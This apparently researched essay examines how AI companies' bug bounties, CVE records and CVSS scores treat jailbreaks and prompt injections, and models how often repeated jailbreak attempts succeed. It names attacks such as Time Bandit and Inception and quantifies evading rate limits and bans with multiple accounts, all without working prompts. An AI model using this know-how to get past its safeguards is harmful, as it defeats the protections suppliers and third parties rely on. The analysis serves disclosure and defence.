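In December 2024, Microsoft's bug bounty for Copilot offered between $4,000 and $30,000 but excluded prompt injections that "generate content that is shown only to the attacker", which describes nearly every chatbot jailbreak. Meta's stated exclusion is narrower, covering AI problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", according to Piao and colleagues. That rule would not exclude a jailbreak that worked almost every time, though Meta could still reject it for another reason.

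Anthropic runs a public security bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programs. The 7 May 2026 version covers only flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address with enough detail to replicate them, but doesn't promise payment for these reports.

Most of these exclusions depend on whom the attack harms. OpenAI and Google will pay for a message that makes an assistant leak its user's data, but their public programs don't pay a user who gets the same assistant to give a drug recipe. Google's explanation, quoted by Piao and colleagues, is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is true of the software, but a dangerous answer could also harm third parties.

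### What 264 companies accept

To see how common such exclusions are, Piao and colleagues compiled a list of 264 suppliers from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research company. They looked for each supplier's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through web searches, and in security.txt files, where websites state how to report flaws, then cross-checked the results against the suppliers' own sites. They found 168 documents, and 48 suppliers mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

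The researchers divided the AI-related text from those 48 suppliers into 422 passages and classified them by hand. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, at 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then counted how often suppliers placed each kind of flaw in or out of scope. The first row below combines flaws that suppliers defined by the security goal violated, such as unauthorised access to data.

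| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of a security goal | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 27% figure for jailbreaking is based on only 11 mentions. Three suppliers, about 1% of those in the study, explicitly accepted jailbreaks, and two more acceptances among the 11 would have raised the figure to 45%. The data also end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty. Still, a few changed policies wouldn't close the gap in acceptance between jailbreaks and ordinary security failures.

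How a flaw is described also matters. All nine mentions of data access and all eight mentions of authorisation were in scope. Someone who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's files could call the method a jailbreak or the result unauthorised access, and the second description would probably be better received.

While 36% of the suppliers had no reporting channel, only 8% of those that provide models lacked one. A researcher with a jailbreak for a leading chatbot will therefore usually find somewhere to send it. Getting the supplier to treat it as a security report is harder. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Cohere and GitHub, directed reports of AI problems to a separate form or address and paid nothing for them.

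### Programs that pay for jailbreaks

Some companies that exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties pay well for them through separate programs. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet deployed. In May 2025, the maximum was $25,000, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Participants attacked Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

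By 2026 Anthropic was offering up to $35,000 for techniques that got its models to answer a fixed set of harmful biological questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Participants needed relevant experience and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI's biology bounties work similarly. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, starting from an empty chat and without setting off moderation. The first team to do it with several prompts would get $10,000. For GPT-5.5, the company reduced the test to five questions. OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent on 9 July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The program covers GPT-5.6 and later models and was still taking applications in late October.

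The largest of these rewards are for universal jailbreaks, whether or not they transfer to other companies' models. To earn OpenAI's full reward, a prompt must get the model to answer all five questions. It doesn't have to work on any other chatbot, and working on others would not make up for a missed question.

Anthropic also has a newer HackerOne program for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. When Anthropic announced the program during the redeployment of Fable 5, it invited researchers to submit these jailbreaks for review but didn't mention payment. The program doesn't count techniques that reveal Claude's system prompts, since Anthropic publishes them itself. VulnCheck, however, assigned a CVE ID to OpsTree REMS for revealing its system prompt, so whether a revealed prompt is a security problem depends partly on whether the supplier meant to keep it secret.

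In June 2026, the *Program Scope* of Mozilla's 0DIN listed 41 models and products from 14 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, plus a category for other models. 0DIN pays between $500 and $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's safeguards and up to $15,000 for extracting its weights. It refuses jailbreaks about illicit substances for some models, including all of Anthropic's, but has no such limit for OpenAI's or Google's. A jailbreak that produces a drug recipe could therefore earn a reward on GPT-5.5 but not on Claude.

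A jailbreak that earns a bounty is often no more likely to get a CVE ID than one that is rejected. A CVE record needs a public reference, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. A winning jailbreak therefore could not have a record unless OpenAI published something about it. The secrecy is easy to defend for biological weapons, but it makes the jailbreaks companies value most among the least likely to appear in any public list.

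### Reasons to refuse and reasons to pay

OpenAI objects that jailbreaks can't be fixed directly, and Google has likewise written that fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible". A company normally pays a bounty for the chance to remove a flaw, so it gets much less from a report that leads only to a block on one wording. Piao and colleagues reply that such statements amount to admitting that AI companies ship products they can never fully repair. This is a fair criticism of the products, though it doesn't by itself show that paying for each jailbreak would make them safer.

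OpenAI's own biology bounty is better evidence against the objection. The company pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, although it is no more a discrete bug than an ordinary jailbreak and may be harder to fix. Under the terms, the winner doesn't have to propose a fix. OpenAI evidently finds some jailbreaks worth knowing about even without a clean patch, probably because of the harm they could do. A company can also use a report to retrain a filter or watch for similar attempts without a permanent fix.

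A more practical problem is that a jailbreak can have endless variants. Companies commonly pay only for the first report of a flaw, and Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. With React, engineers could compare two reports by looking at the faulty lines of code. Jailbreaks are harder to compare, because two texts that look different may exploit the same weakness, and two that look alike may need different countermeasures. A company that paid for each text could keep paying for paraphrases, but it often couldn't pay by cause instead because it wouldn't know what the cause was.

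Ordinary bounties already have ways to limit this. Anthropic is working on a broad fix for attacks that bypass the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding tool, and expects to close new reports as duplicates if the fix will cover them. Microsoft likewise excluded patterns for which it was investigating broad mitigations. A company could accept jailbreaks on the same terms, paying for a new technique and then closing reports of its variants until the next version of the filter. Researchers would have to trust the company's judgment about what was new, and bounty programs already often face disputes over that.

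A fixed test avoids most of those disputes. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a challenge in which participants had to get past eight levels. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first to do so with one universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to do so with several jailbreaks. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats, and four teams shared $55,000. HackerOne called one of the four teams' jailbreaks "borderline-universal", so the fixed levels didn't remove the need for judgment. But Anthropic knew roughly what it might have to pay and didn't have to reward thousands of near-copies.

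OpenAI and Google also exclude content that anyone can find. This makes sense if a company wants to reward only reports of added harm, because a recipe on the first page of search results is no more dangerous when a chatbot repeats it. But the answer a jailbreak produces is a poor measure of the technique. A careful researcher might demonstrate a jailbreak with a harmless or widely known recipe to avoid producing something dangerous, and lose the reward even though the same text might work on a far worse question. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem by choosing the questions themselves and vetting the people who try them.

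*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* goes further, arguing that every leading AI company should pay for any example of a model giving substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and should open its programs to the public as far as possible. Many people already look for jailbreaks and post them online for fun, so a reward might bring some of those findings to the supplier instead. The paper suggests that language models could grade the submissions to handle the volume. However, a public reward for answers that help with weapons would encourage strangers to try to produce them, which is a reasonable ground for keeping the biology programs private.

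Piao and colleagues are more cautious. They found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents, while only 5% of suppliers accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. They asked suppliers to at least provide a dedicated way to report these problems and to track the trends, but did not recommend putting the problems in scope.

A company can log a jailbreak, test which versions it affects and give it a number without paying anyone, and for identification those steps would matter more than the money. The arguments about duplicates and easily obtained content are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't justify leaving a serious one without a public reference.

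### One jailbreak reported to five companies

Suppose a researcher finds a text that works on the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The table shows what the researcher could earn for each of two demonstrations of it. It also includes 0DIN, a buyer that covers all five companies. The Microsoft row uses the terms of December 2024.

| Reported to | A drug recipe that is already online | Answers that would help someone make a biological weapon |
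|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nothing | $50,000 if one prompt passes the whole private test |
| Anthropic | Nothing | Up to $35,000 in a private program |
| Google | Nothing | Nothing |
| Microsoft | Nothing | Nothing |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear |
| 0DIN | $500 to $1,000, but not for Claude | $500 to $1,000 |

Each company checks for duplicates among the reports it has received or the problems it already knows about. A researcher who reports a text to OpenAI can therefore still report it to Anthropic, and one text sent to five companies counts as five reports, each decided separately. The researcher could in principle collect $85,000 from OpenAI and Anthropic for one discovery, if both admitted the researcher to their private programs and the text passed both tests.

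Microsoft's bug bounty excluded flaws that the wider security community already knew about or that Microsoft had learned of through public disclosure. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak after hearing from the first company, a company that receives the report later may refuse to pay. Under the CVE rules, however, a Root must consider a refused report only if the jailbreak has been published. A researcher may therefore have to choose between keeping a chance of payment and getting a decision on a CVE ID.

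A bounty claim can even be weaker if the jailbreak transfers to other chatbots. Google's abuse rules excluded harm that was "already possible with other tools", and if a jailbreak works on four other chatbots, other tools can give the same answer. Each of the five companies could make this argument by pointing to the other four. On that reading, the rule would exclude a jailbreak because it affected too many products, which Google can hardly have intended.

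0DIN gave one case number to the earlier jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and Grok 2, but its terms don't specify whether it pays once per discovery or once per model. At the highest rate for a jailbreak, the finder would receive $1,000 for one payment or $3,000 for three. A single payment seems fairer for the work of finding the jailbreak, since trying it on another chatbot takes little effort, though each supplier still has to confirm and block it separately. 0DIN's subscribers share the cost of a discovery, whereas a company that pays for a transferable jailbreak on its own also helps its competitors if they learn about it.

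Whether other suppliers hear of a jailbreak depends partly on the researcher's contract. Anthropic promises in its public security bounty never to stop researchers reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But that bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the private programs that pay for them require non-disclosure agreements. A researcher who wins OpenAI's $50,000 may not be free to warn Anthropic that the same prompt works on Claude, unless the agreement makes an exception for other suppliers.

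When an app is built on someone else's model, the researcher may also not know which supplier to tell. Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers either forward relevant reports to the model's supplier or disclose which AI services they use and direct researchers to the right policy. In the earlier travel app example, either approach would get the report to Alder's supplier. There is a small precedent for passing reports on in Anthropic's security bounty, which may pay $100 for a vulnerability that another organisation fixes after Anthropic has coordinated the response.

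A coordination centre can spare the researcher five separate submissions by contacting the suppliers itself, as CERT/CC did for Inception. It can't make a supplier pay, or keep a safeguard working after the supplier has closed the case. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (December 2026), a Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, reported a complaint from a researcher who had described seven jailbreaks with colleagues from CERT. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked his reports of both "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market listing, he tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. This is a secondhand report of his own account, and Anthropic may have blocked the prompts for a time and then lost the protection in a later model. Claude's customers had no easy way to check, because CERT/CC's note listed Anthropic's status only as "Unknown".

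## What CVSS gives when applied to a jailbreak

CERT/CC published no CVSS score for Time Bandit, the ChatGPT jailbreak that worked even for people who hadn't logged in. Under CVSS 3.1, it could score 0.0, 5.3 or 7.5, depending only on how much a forbidden answer is judged to damage the chatbot's integrity. The rules don't specify how to judge this.

### The version 3.1 formula

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer incident response teams, owns CVSS. The latest version of CVSS, 4.0, came out in November 2023, but many records still use 3.1, including GitLab's and Microsoft's records of prompt injections. The table shows the weights from FIRST's version 3.1 specification.

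| Metric | What the scorer decides | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone else must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
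| Scope | Whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component | No weight, but it selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the attack destroys | None 0, low 0.22, high 0.56 |

If the scope changes, the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the calculation for an unchanged scope, in which *L* stands for the combined loss:

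Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

*L* = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × *L*

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

CVSS rounds the result up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack is. When the scope changes, the impact is 7.52 × (*L* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*L* − 0.02)¹⁵, and CVSS multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08. Meta's answers for the React flaw give about 10.7, which CVSS caps at 10.0.

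### Scoring Time Bandit

Anyone on the internet could reach ChatGPT, so the Attack Vector is Network. User Interaction is None because the metric counts only actions by people other than the attacker.

The Privileges Required rating depends on the route. Ordinary chat needed no account, but the route through ChatGPT's web search did, which suggests a rating of Low for that route. However, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) advises that self-created accounts generally don't count as a privilege requirement if attackers can grant themselves privileges as part of the attack. A scorer who applied that advice to version 3.1 might choose None for both routes.

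Scoring attack complexity takes more guesswork. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (NIST, 2026) includes an ordinary software flaw whose complexity NIST rated low and GitHub had rated high. NIST's analyst had found no race condition, target-specific secret or need to intercept traffic. Time Bandit needed none of these either, and CERT/CC reproduced it several times, so low seems the better rating. But CVSS version 4.0 reserves the high rating for attacks that must evade "security-enhancing techniques", which could describe any jailbreak.

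Scope is probably unchanged if the model and its safeguards count as one product. A scorer who treated a separate filter as the vulnerable component and the model as another component could argue that Scope is changed.

Suppose Time Bandit produced only the drug recipe from the earlier example. The recipe is no secret of OpenAI's or of another user's, and ChatGPT keeps running, so there is no loss of confidentiality or availability. That leaves integrity, and FIRST's definitions offer some support for each of the three possible answers:

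- **None.** FIRST ties a loss of integrity to unauthorised changes to a system's data. The recipe appears in the attacker's own chat and changes nobody's files.
- **Low.** FIRST also describes integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information". ChatGPT has produced something its supplier tried to prevent, but the effect is limited to one conversation.
- **High.** FIRST's description of a high loss includes "a complete loss of protection", which could fit a universal jailbreak that defeats every restriction.

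None is the most faithful integrity rating for the recipe. FIRST's descriptions of low and high integrity losses mostly concern an attacker's power to modify data, and the protection they mention seems to be protection of that data. A recipe can also be accurate, so it would be odd to call it a failure of veracity.

If the attack needs no account and has low complexity, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. A low integrity loss adds 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412, for a total of 5.299, which rounds up to 5.3. A high integrity loss adds 3.595 instead, for a total of 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. The table shows how the score changes with the other doubtful answers.

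| Other answers | No integrity loss | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account, low complexity, scope unchanged | 0.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Account required | 0.0 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| High complexity | 0.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Scope changed | 0.0 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

FIRST calls scores from 0.1 to 3.9 low, those from 4.0 to 6.9 medium and those from 7.0 to 8.9 high. The answer on integrity alone therefore moves Time Bandit from no severity to medium or high. Only 1.4 points of the jump from 0.0 to 5.3 come from the integrity loss. The other 3.9 are for how easy the attack is, which adds to the score only if there is some loss.

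The score also doesn't depend on what the jailbreak produces. A prompt that gets ChatGPT to swear and one that gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent would both score 0.0 under the strict reading. If a scorer rated the integrity loss as high instead, both would get 7.5, the same score NVD gave EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that exposed confidential data.

The GitLab prompt injection is much easier to score because the attacker read a private issue, which is plainly a loss of confidentiality. With high complexity, low privileges, required user interaction and a high confidentiality loss, the formula gives 4.8. GitLab published 6.4, which is what the formula gives if one other loss is also rated high. Scorers still had some room for judgment, but a 0.0 would have been unreasonable.

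### What version 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 uses a lookup table instead of a formula of this kind. FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 sets, and experts compared representative combinations to rank the sets by severity. A calculator looks up the score for a set and subtracts a little for combinations less severe than the worst one in it.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also adds a metric, attack requirements, for conditions in the target that the attacker doesn't control. It divides required user interaction into passive and active, and replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to "subsequent systems".

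For Time Bandit without an account, FIRST's calculator gives 0.0 for no integrity loss, 6.9 for a low loss and 8.7 for a high loss. With an account, the scores are 0.0, 5.3 and 7.1. The gap between no loss and a low loss is wider than in version 3.1. INCIBE's 8.7 for the jailbreak of the Millie chatbot also came from a single high loss, but to confidentiality rather than integrity.

The separate ratings help with AI agents. If a user jailbreaks an agent and makes it delete files on another company's server, the scorer can record a high integrity loss in a subsequent system. The ratings don't help with the drug recipe, because FIRST defines a system as a set of "computing logic", which doesn't include a person who might take the drug.

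FIRST does have a metric for injuries to people, called Safety. A supplier can add it as supplemental information, which never changes the score. An organisation that uses the product can also enter it among the environmental metrics, which adjust the score to local conditions, and this can raise the score.

The Safety metric applies when someone "can be predictably injured" because of the attack and the injury would be major or worse. It would fit a jailbreak that let a user change a patient's dose through a hospital system that controls drug pumps. It fits the recipe poorly, because someone has to make the drug and someone has to take it before anyone is hurt. For the environmental form, FIRST also expects the attack to affect the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system, so a scorer who has decided that the recipe affects neither can't use Safety to raise the score.

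Even where Safety applies, the people at risk may have no say in the score. FIRST leaves environmental metrics to the organisations that use a product, and a stranger harmed by a drug recipe from ChatGPT is not one of its customers. NIST doesn't supply environmental or supplemental metrics in NVD, so NVD wouldn't provide a Safety rating either.

SSVC, CISA's decision framework, defines harm more broadly. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* covers injuries, property damage, environmental damage and financial losses, including damage to other parties. This is closer to the harm a jailbreak might do, but a scorer would still have to decide how much of that harm to attribute to the chatbot.

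FIRST does not appear to have issued guidance on scoring attacks on AI models. In September 2025, its page for the group that maintains the standard, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System SIG*, described work on better documentation and examples for version 4.0 but didn't mention AI. FIRST's vulnerability conference in April 2026 did cover AI, according to SecurityBrief US, but as a tool for attackers and defenders. FIRST already publishes worked examples for other kinds of flaw, and one for a jailbreak would resolve much of the doubt about integrity.

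### A study of 56 attacks

In December 2024, Mansour Bahar and Wazan published an early test of scoring systems on language models, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types. They split jailbreaks into two of these types, depending on whether the attacker could see inside the model (white-box) or not (black-box). They scored each attack with CVSS 3.1, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD, which Microsoft developed, averages five ratings out of 10, and the OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact.

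Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) rated the attacks, and the researchers averaged the models' answers. They also read the models' reasoning and challenged apparent mistakes. GPT-4o at first rated white-box jailbreaks as harming only confidentiality, but changed its answer after the researchers asked a rather leading question about whether the attacks targeted integrity. Llama 3.2 wrongly counted the attacker as the user in the "user interaction" metric.

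As a check, the researchers had the models score nine older CVE records, and the combined CVSS answers matched NVD's exactly on seven. This is weaker evidence than it seems because NVD's answers had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Most of the 56 attacks had no published score that the models could have learned.

The answers varied little on several CVSS metrics. The attack vector was network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and no attack affected availability. The researchers measured variation in the answers by entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same answer. The entropy for attack vector is about 0.13 bits, compared with 2 bits if the attacks were spread evenly over the four possible answers. Only attack complexity varied enough for the researchers to consider it useful. The other systems also did little to distinguish the attacks, and SSVC put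 47 of the 56 in its most urgent category.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that severity scoring systems such as CVSS are inadequate for attacks on language models, mainly because they focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which these attacks often don't target, and because many of their questions offer only two or three answers. They suggested adding attack success rates and harms such as misinformation and lost trust.

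However, the total CVSS scores varied more than this suggests. Four of the published scores, all for jailbreaks, don't follow from the answers listed beside them. For example, two black-box jailbreaks are listed at 7.2 but should score 5.8. The table uses scores recalculated from the study's answers.

| Type of attack | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
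| Black-box jailbreak | 3.7 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Prompt injection | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Evasion (inputs altered to mislead a model) | 5.9 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Model extraction | 6.8 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Model inference | 6.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 5.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

Black-box jailbreaks, the type closest to Time Bandit, range from low to high severity. Much of that range comes from the integrity rating, which was none for three of them, low for two and high for three. The models were also inconsistent between scoring systems. For the PAIR jailbreak, they rated the loss of confidentiality low and the loss of integrity high under CVSS, but gave confidentiality 8 and integrity 1 on OWASP's 10-point scales.

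Model inference, which mostly reveals whether a particular text was in the training data, has the highest average score because the models rated the loss of confidentiality as high every time. Victims do lose some privacy, but these attacks seem unlikely to be generally worse than jailbreaks.

The study also had no independent ranking of the attacks. Equally severe attacks should get the same score, so a lack of variety in the scores doesn't prove that a scoring system has failed. PAIR's contradictory ratings are better evidence of a problem, because only the scoring system changed.

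Later work gives more reason to be careful about using language models as raters. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had five families of models score more than 31,000 recent CVE records and found that the models often made mistakes on the same records. Averaging three models can't remove an error that all three make. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) compared models' answers with supplier-confirmed CVSS scores for 240 bug bounty reports. The models' errors tended to go in particular directions and came from misreading the limits of CVSS's definitions, similar to the mistakes Mansour Bahar and Wazan had to correct by hand.

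Two other papers from 2026 tested CVSS itself on AI systems. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* applied version 3.1 to language models used in healthcare and found no direct way to represent attacks that run up a company's computing bill or trap an agent in a loop. The researchers had to approximate these attacks with the existing metrics, which gave different kinds of attack similar exploitability values. This result supports the 2024 finding on the exploitability questions without relying on language models for the scores.

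*SkillVetBench* (2026) used version 4.0 to score malicious "skills", packages of instructions that people add to AI agents. Prompt injections averaged 3.57. Skills that exposed data averaged only 1.84, even though a language model judged them suspicious. According to the paper, the danger lay in what the instructions would make an agent do later, which a score based on the package alone doesn't capture. CVSS therefore works well for data leaks like GitLab's, where the attacker demonstrably reads a private issue, but less well when the leak depends on an agent's future behaviour.

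### The defence of CVSS

Defenders of CVSS can reply that much of this criticism faults it for failing to measure risk, which it was never meant to do. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section on the principle that CVSS measures severity, not risk. INCIBE-CERT's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* warns against using CVSS as the only tool for assessing risk. FIRST's specification lists financial losses, the number of affected customers and threats to life or property among the factors outside the scope of CVSS.

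On this view, 0.0 is the right score for the drug recipe because the jailbreak did no technical damage to ChatGPT, and anyone worried about the drug should assess that danger separately. A narrow scale lets two analysts agree on whether an attacker read a file without first agreeing on how harmful the contents were. It also lets a supplier in one country use the same scale as a customer in another.

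The defence is convincing on harm to third parties but less convincing on the integrity question, which concerns technical severity. If three competent scorers can defend scores of 0.0, 5.3 and 7.5 for the same jailbreak, CVSS isn't measuring its technical severity reliably.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adjusting base scores with threat and environmental information, but a team with hundreds of open flaws may sort them by base score alone. A jailbreak scored 0.0 would then be at the bottom of the list. Threat information couldn't raise the score, even if it proved that criminals were using the jailbreak every day, because version 4.0 already assumes that attackers are using a flaw unless someone enters a lower value.

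### Who would assign the score

NVD's analysts used to add their own severity score to every CVE record, even when the CNA had already supplied one. NIST ended this practice on 15 April 2026, after annual submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). NVD now routinely enriches only the flaws it considers a priority. If the CNA has supplied a score, NIST doesn't normally add its own, though anyone can email to request one.

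*Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) examined the first two months of the new policy. Suppliers and other CNAs published 13,441 records that weren't later rejected, and NIST gave its own CVSS scores to 2,645 of them, or about 20%. Bos thought the share was low probably because NIST didn't score records that a CNA had already scored. He also noted that FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, requires suppliers to use NIST's version 3 score, which NIST often no longer provides.

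A jailbreak of a widely used chatbot might still be a priority for NIST. Its criteria include flaws that affect federal systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), and some agencies use commercial chatbots. But if the CNA had already scored the jailbreak, NIST would not normally rescore it.

In most cases the score would therefore come from the CNA that assigned the CVE ID, which for a chatbot is often its supplier. OpenAI, for example, would be scoring a failure of its own safeguards. It could reasonably argue for 0.0 and would have an obvious interest in doing so. It could also publish no score, since the rules don't require one. Other organisations can provide a score, as CISA did for Salesforce's code-injection flaw and as commercial databases such as VulDB do, but they would have to make the same guess about integrity.

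In the earlier example, Alder, Birch and Cedar would probably have separate CVE IDs for the same transferable jailbreak, and their suppliers could publish scores of 0.0, 5.3 and 7.5. A company that used all three might hurry to deal with Cedar and ignore Alder, even though the jailbreak got the same answer from both.

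## Scoring an attack that works only some of the time

Two jailbreaks could get the same CVSS score even if one works on every attempt and the other on one attempt in 50. CVSS has no field for a success rate, and its attack complexity metric has only two values, too few to represent one. A supplier could publish a rate beside the score, but it would mean little unless readers also knew how many attempts the testers made, which model they tested and when, and what they counted as success.

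### Why a jailbreak has a rate

A language model usually chooses each piece of its answer partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time. Small changes in wording also change the odds. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) made an early case for treating such failures statistically. It argues that problems with machine-learning models, unlike ordinary software flaws, "must satisfy statistical validity thresholds". For example, an easy, repeatable way past a spam filter is worth reporting, but a single email that the filter missed isn't.

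Cattell and colleagues wanted suppliers to publish what a model is meant to do, with error rates where possible. If a supplier had said that fewer than 1% of attempts would get past its safeguards, a jailbreak with a 2% success rate would contradict that claim. Cattell and colleagues didn't propose a numerical threshold themselves, and they thought some failures were unacceptable even once. The supplier could reject a report whose evidence was thin or biased, and the researcher could appeal to an independent panel. Without the panel, a supplier might dismiss a valid report by citing statistics that nobody outside the company can check.

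### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a jailbreak that works 2% of the time, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

| Attempts | Chance of a success at 2% per attempt | At 5% per attempt |
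|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 35 | 51% | 83% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% |

The 2% jailbreak is more likely than not to succeed at least once in 35 attempts, but it would fail any rule that requires success half the time, such as OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents. The chance over many attempts is more relevant for someone who wants a drug recipe, because they can keep asking until they get an answer.

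Repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, a small open model, 50 plainly worded harmful requests. None succeeded when they asked once. When they asked each one 100 times, an automated judge that looked for specific and convincing answers found at least one success for half the requests. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at roughly 42%.

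Published success rates often don't show how many attempts an attack was given. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 attempts per request, while the older one had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time.

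### When the formula is wrong

Real attempts are rarely independent with a fixed success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent with a fixed 4.7% success rate, the figures would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

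The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average of easy and hard cases. Suppose a jailbreak works 4% of the time on half of all forbidden requests and never on the other half. Its average rate is 2%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request have only about a 49% chance of at least one success. If it worked 2% of the time on every request, the chance would be about 87%.

An overall success rate can hide large differences between scenarios, and Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 5 are an extreme case. Prompt injections against the model as it operated a computer, without extra safeguards, worked in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts. All of the successes, about 15, came from one of the 14 test scenarios, so the rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

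Attempts also depend on each other when an attacker rewrites a prompt after each refusal. Rewriting could make later attempts more likely to succeed, but the easy successes may also come first. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks of this kind on two Anthropic models and found that most successes came within the first one or two rounds of rewriting. Repeating the same text doesn't raise the chance of success if the model always gives the same answer to it.

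Suppliers can interrupt the attempts. A limit of ten a day would leave the user of a 2% jailbreak with an 18% chance of success on the first day and would stretch 100 attempts over ten days, which gives the supplier time to notice. Account bans lower the chance itself. If the supplier closes the account after a failed attempt with probability *b*, and the user otherwise carries on, the chance of succeeding before a ban is:

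*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the account banned, a user has about a 29% chance of succeeding before being banned. Opening ten accounts in turn would raise that to about 97%, so bans help mainly when new accounts are hard to get.

A transferable jailbreak weakens both defences. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts on each of five chatbots would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and each supplier would see only 20 attempts.

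### Telling 2% from 5%

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a jailbreak works better on one model than on another, and the true rates are 2% and 5%. One hundred attempts on each model aren't enough. The 2% model would show four or more successes about 14% of the time, and the 5% model would show three or fewer about 26% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed on each model, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates:

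*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

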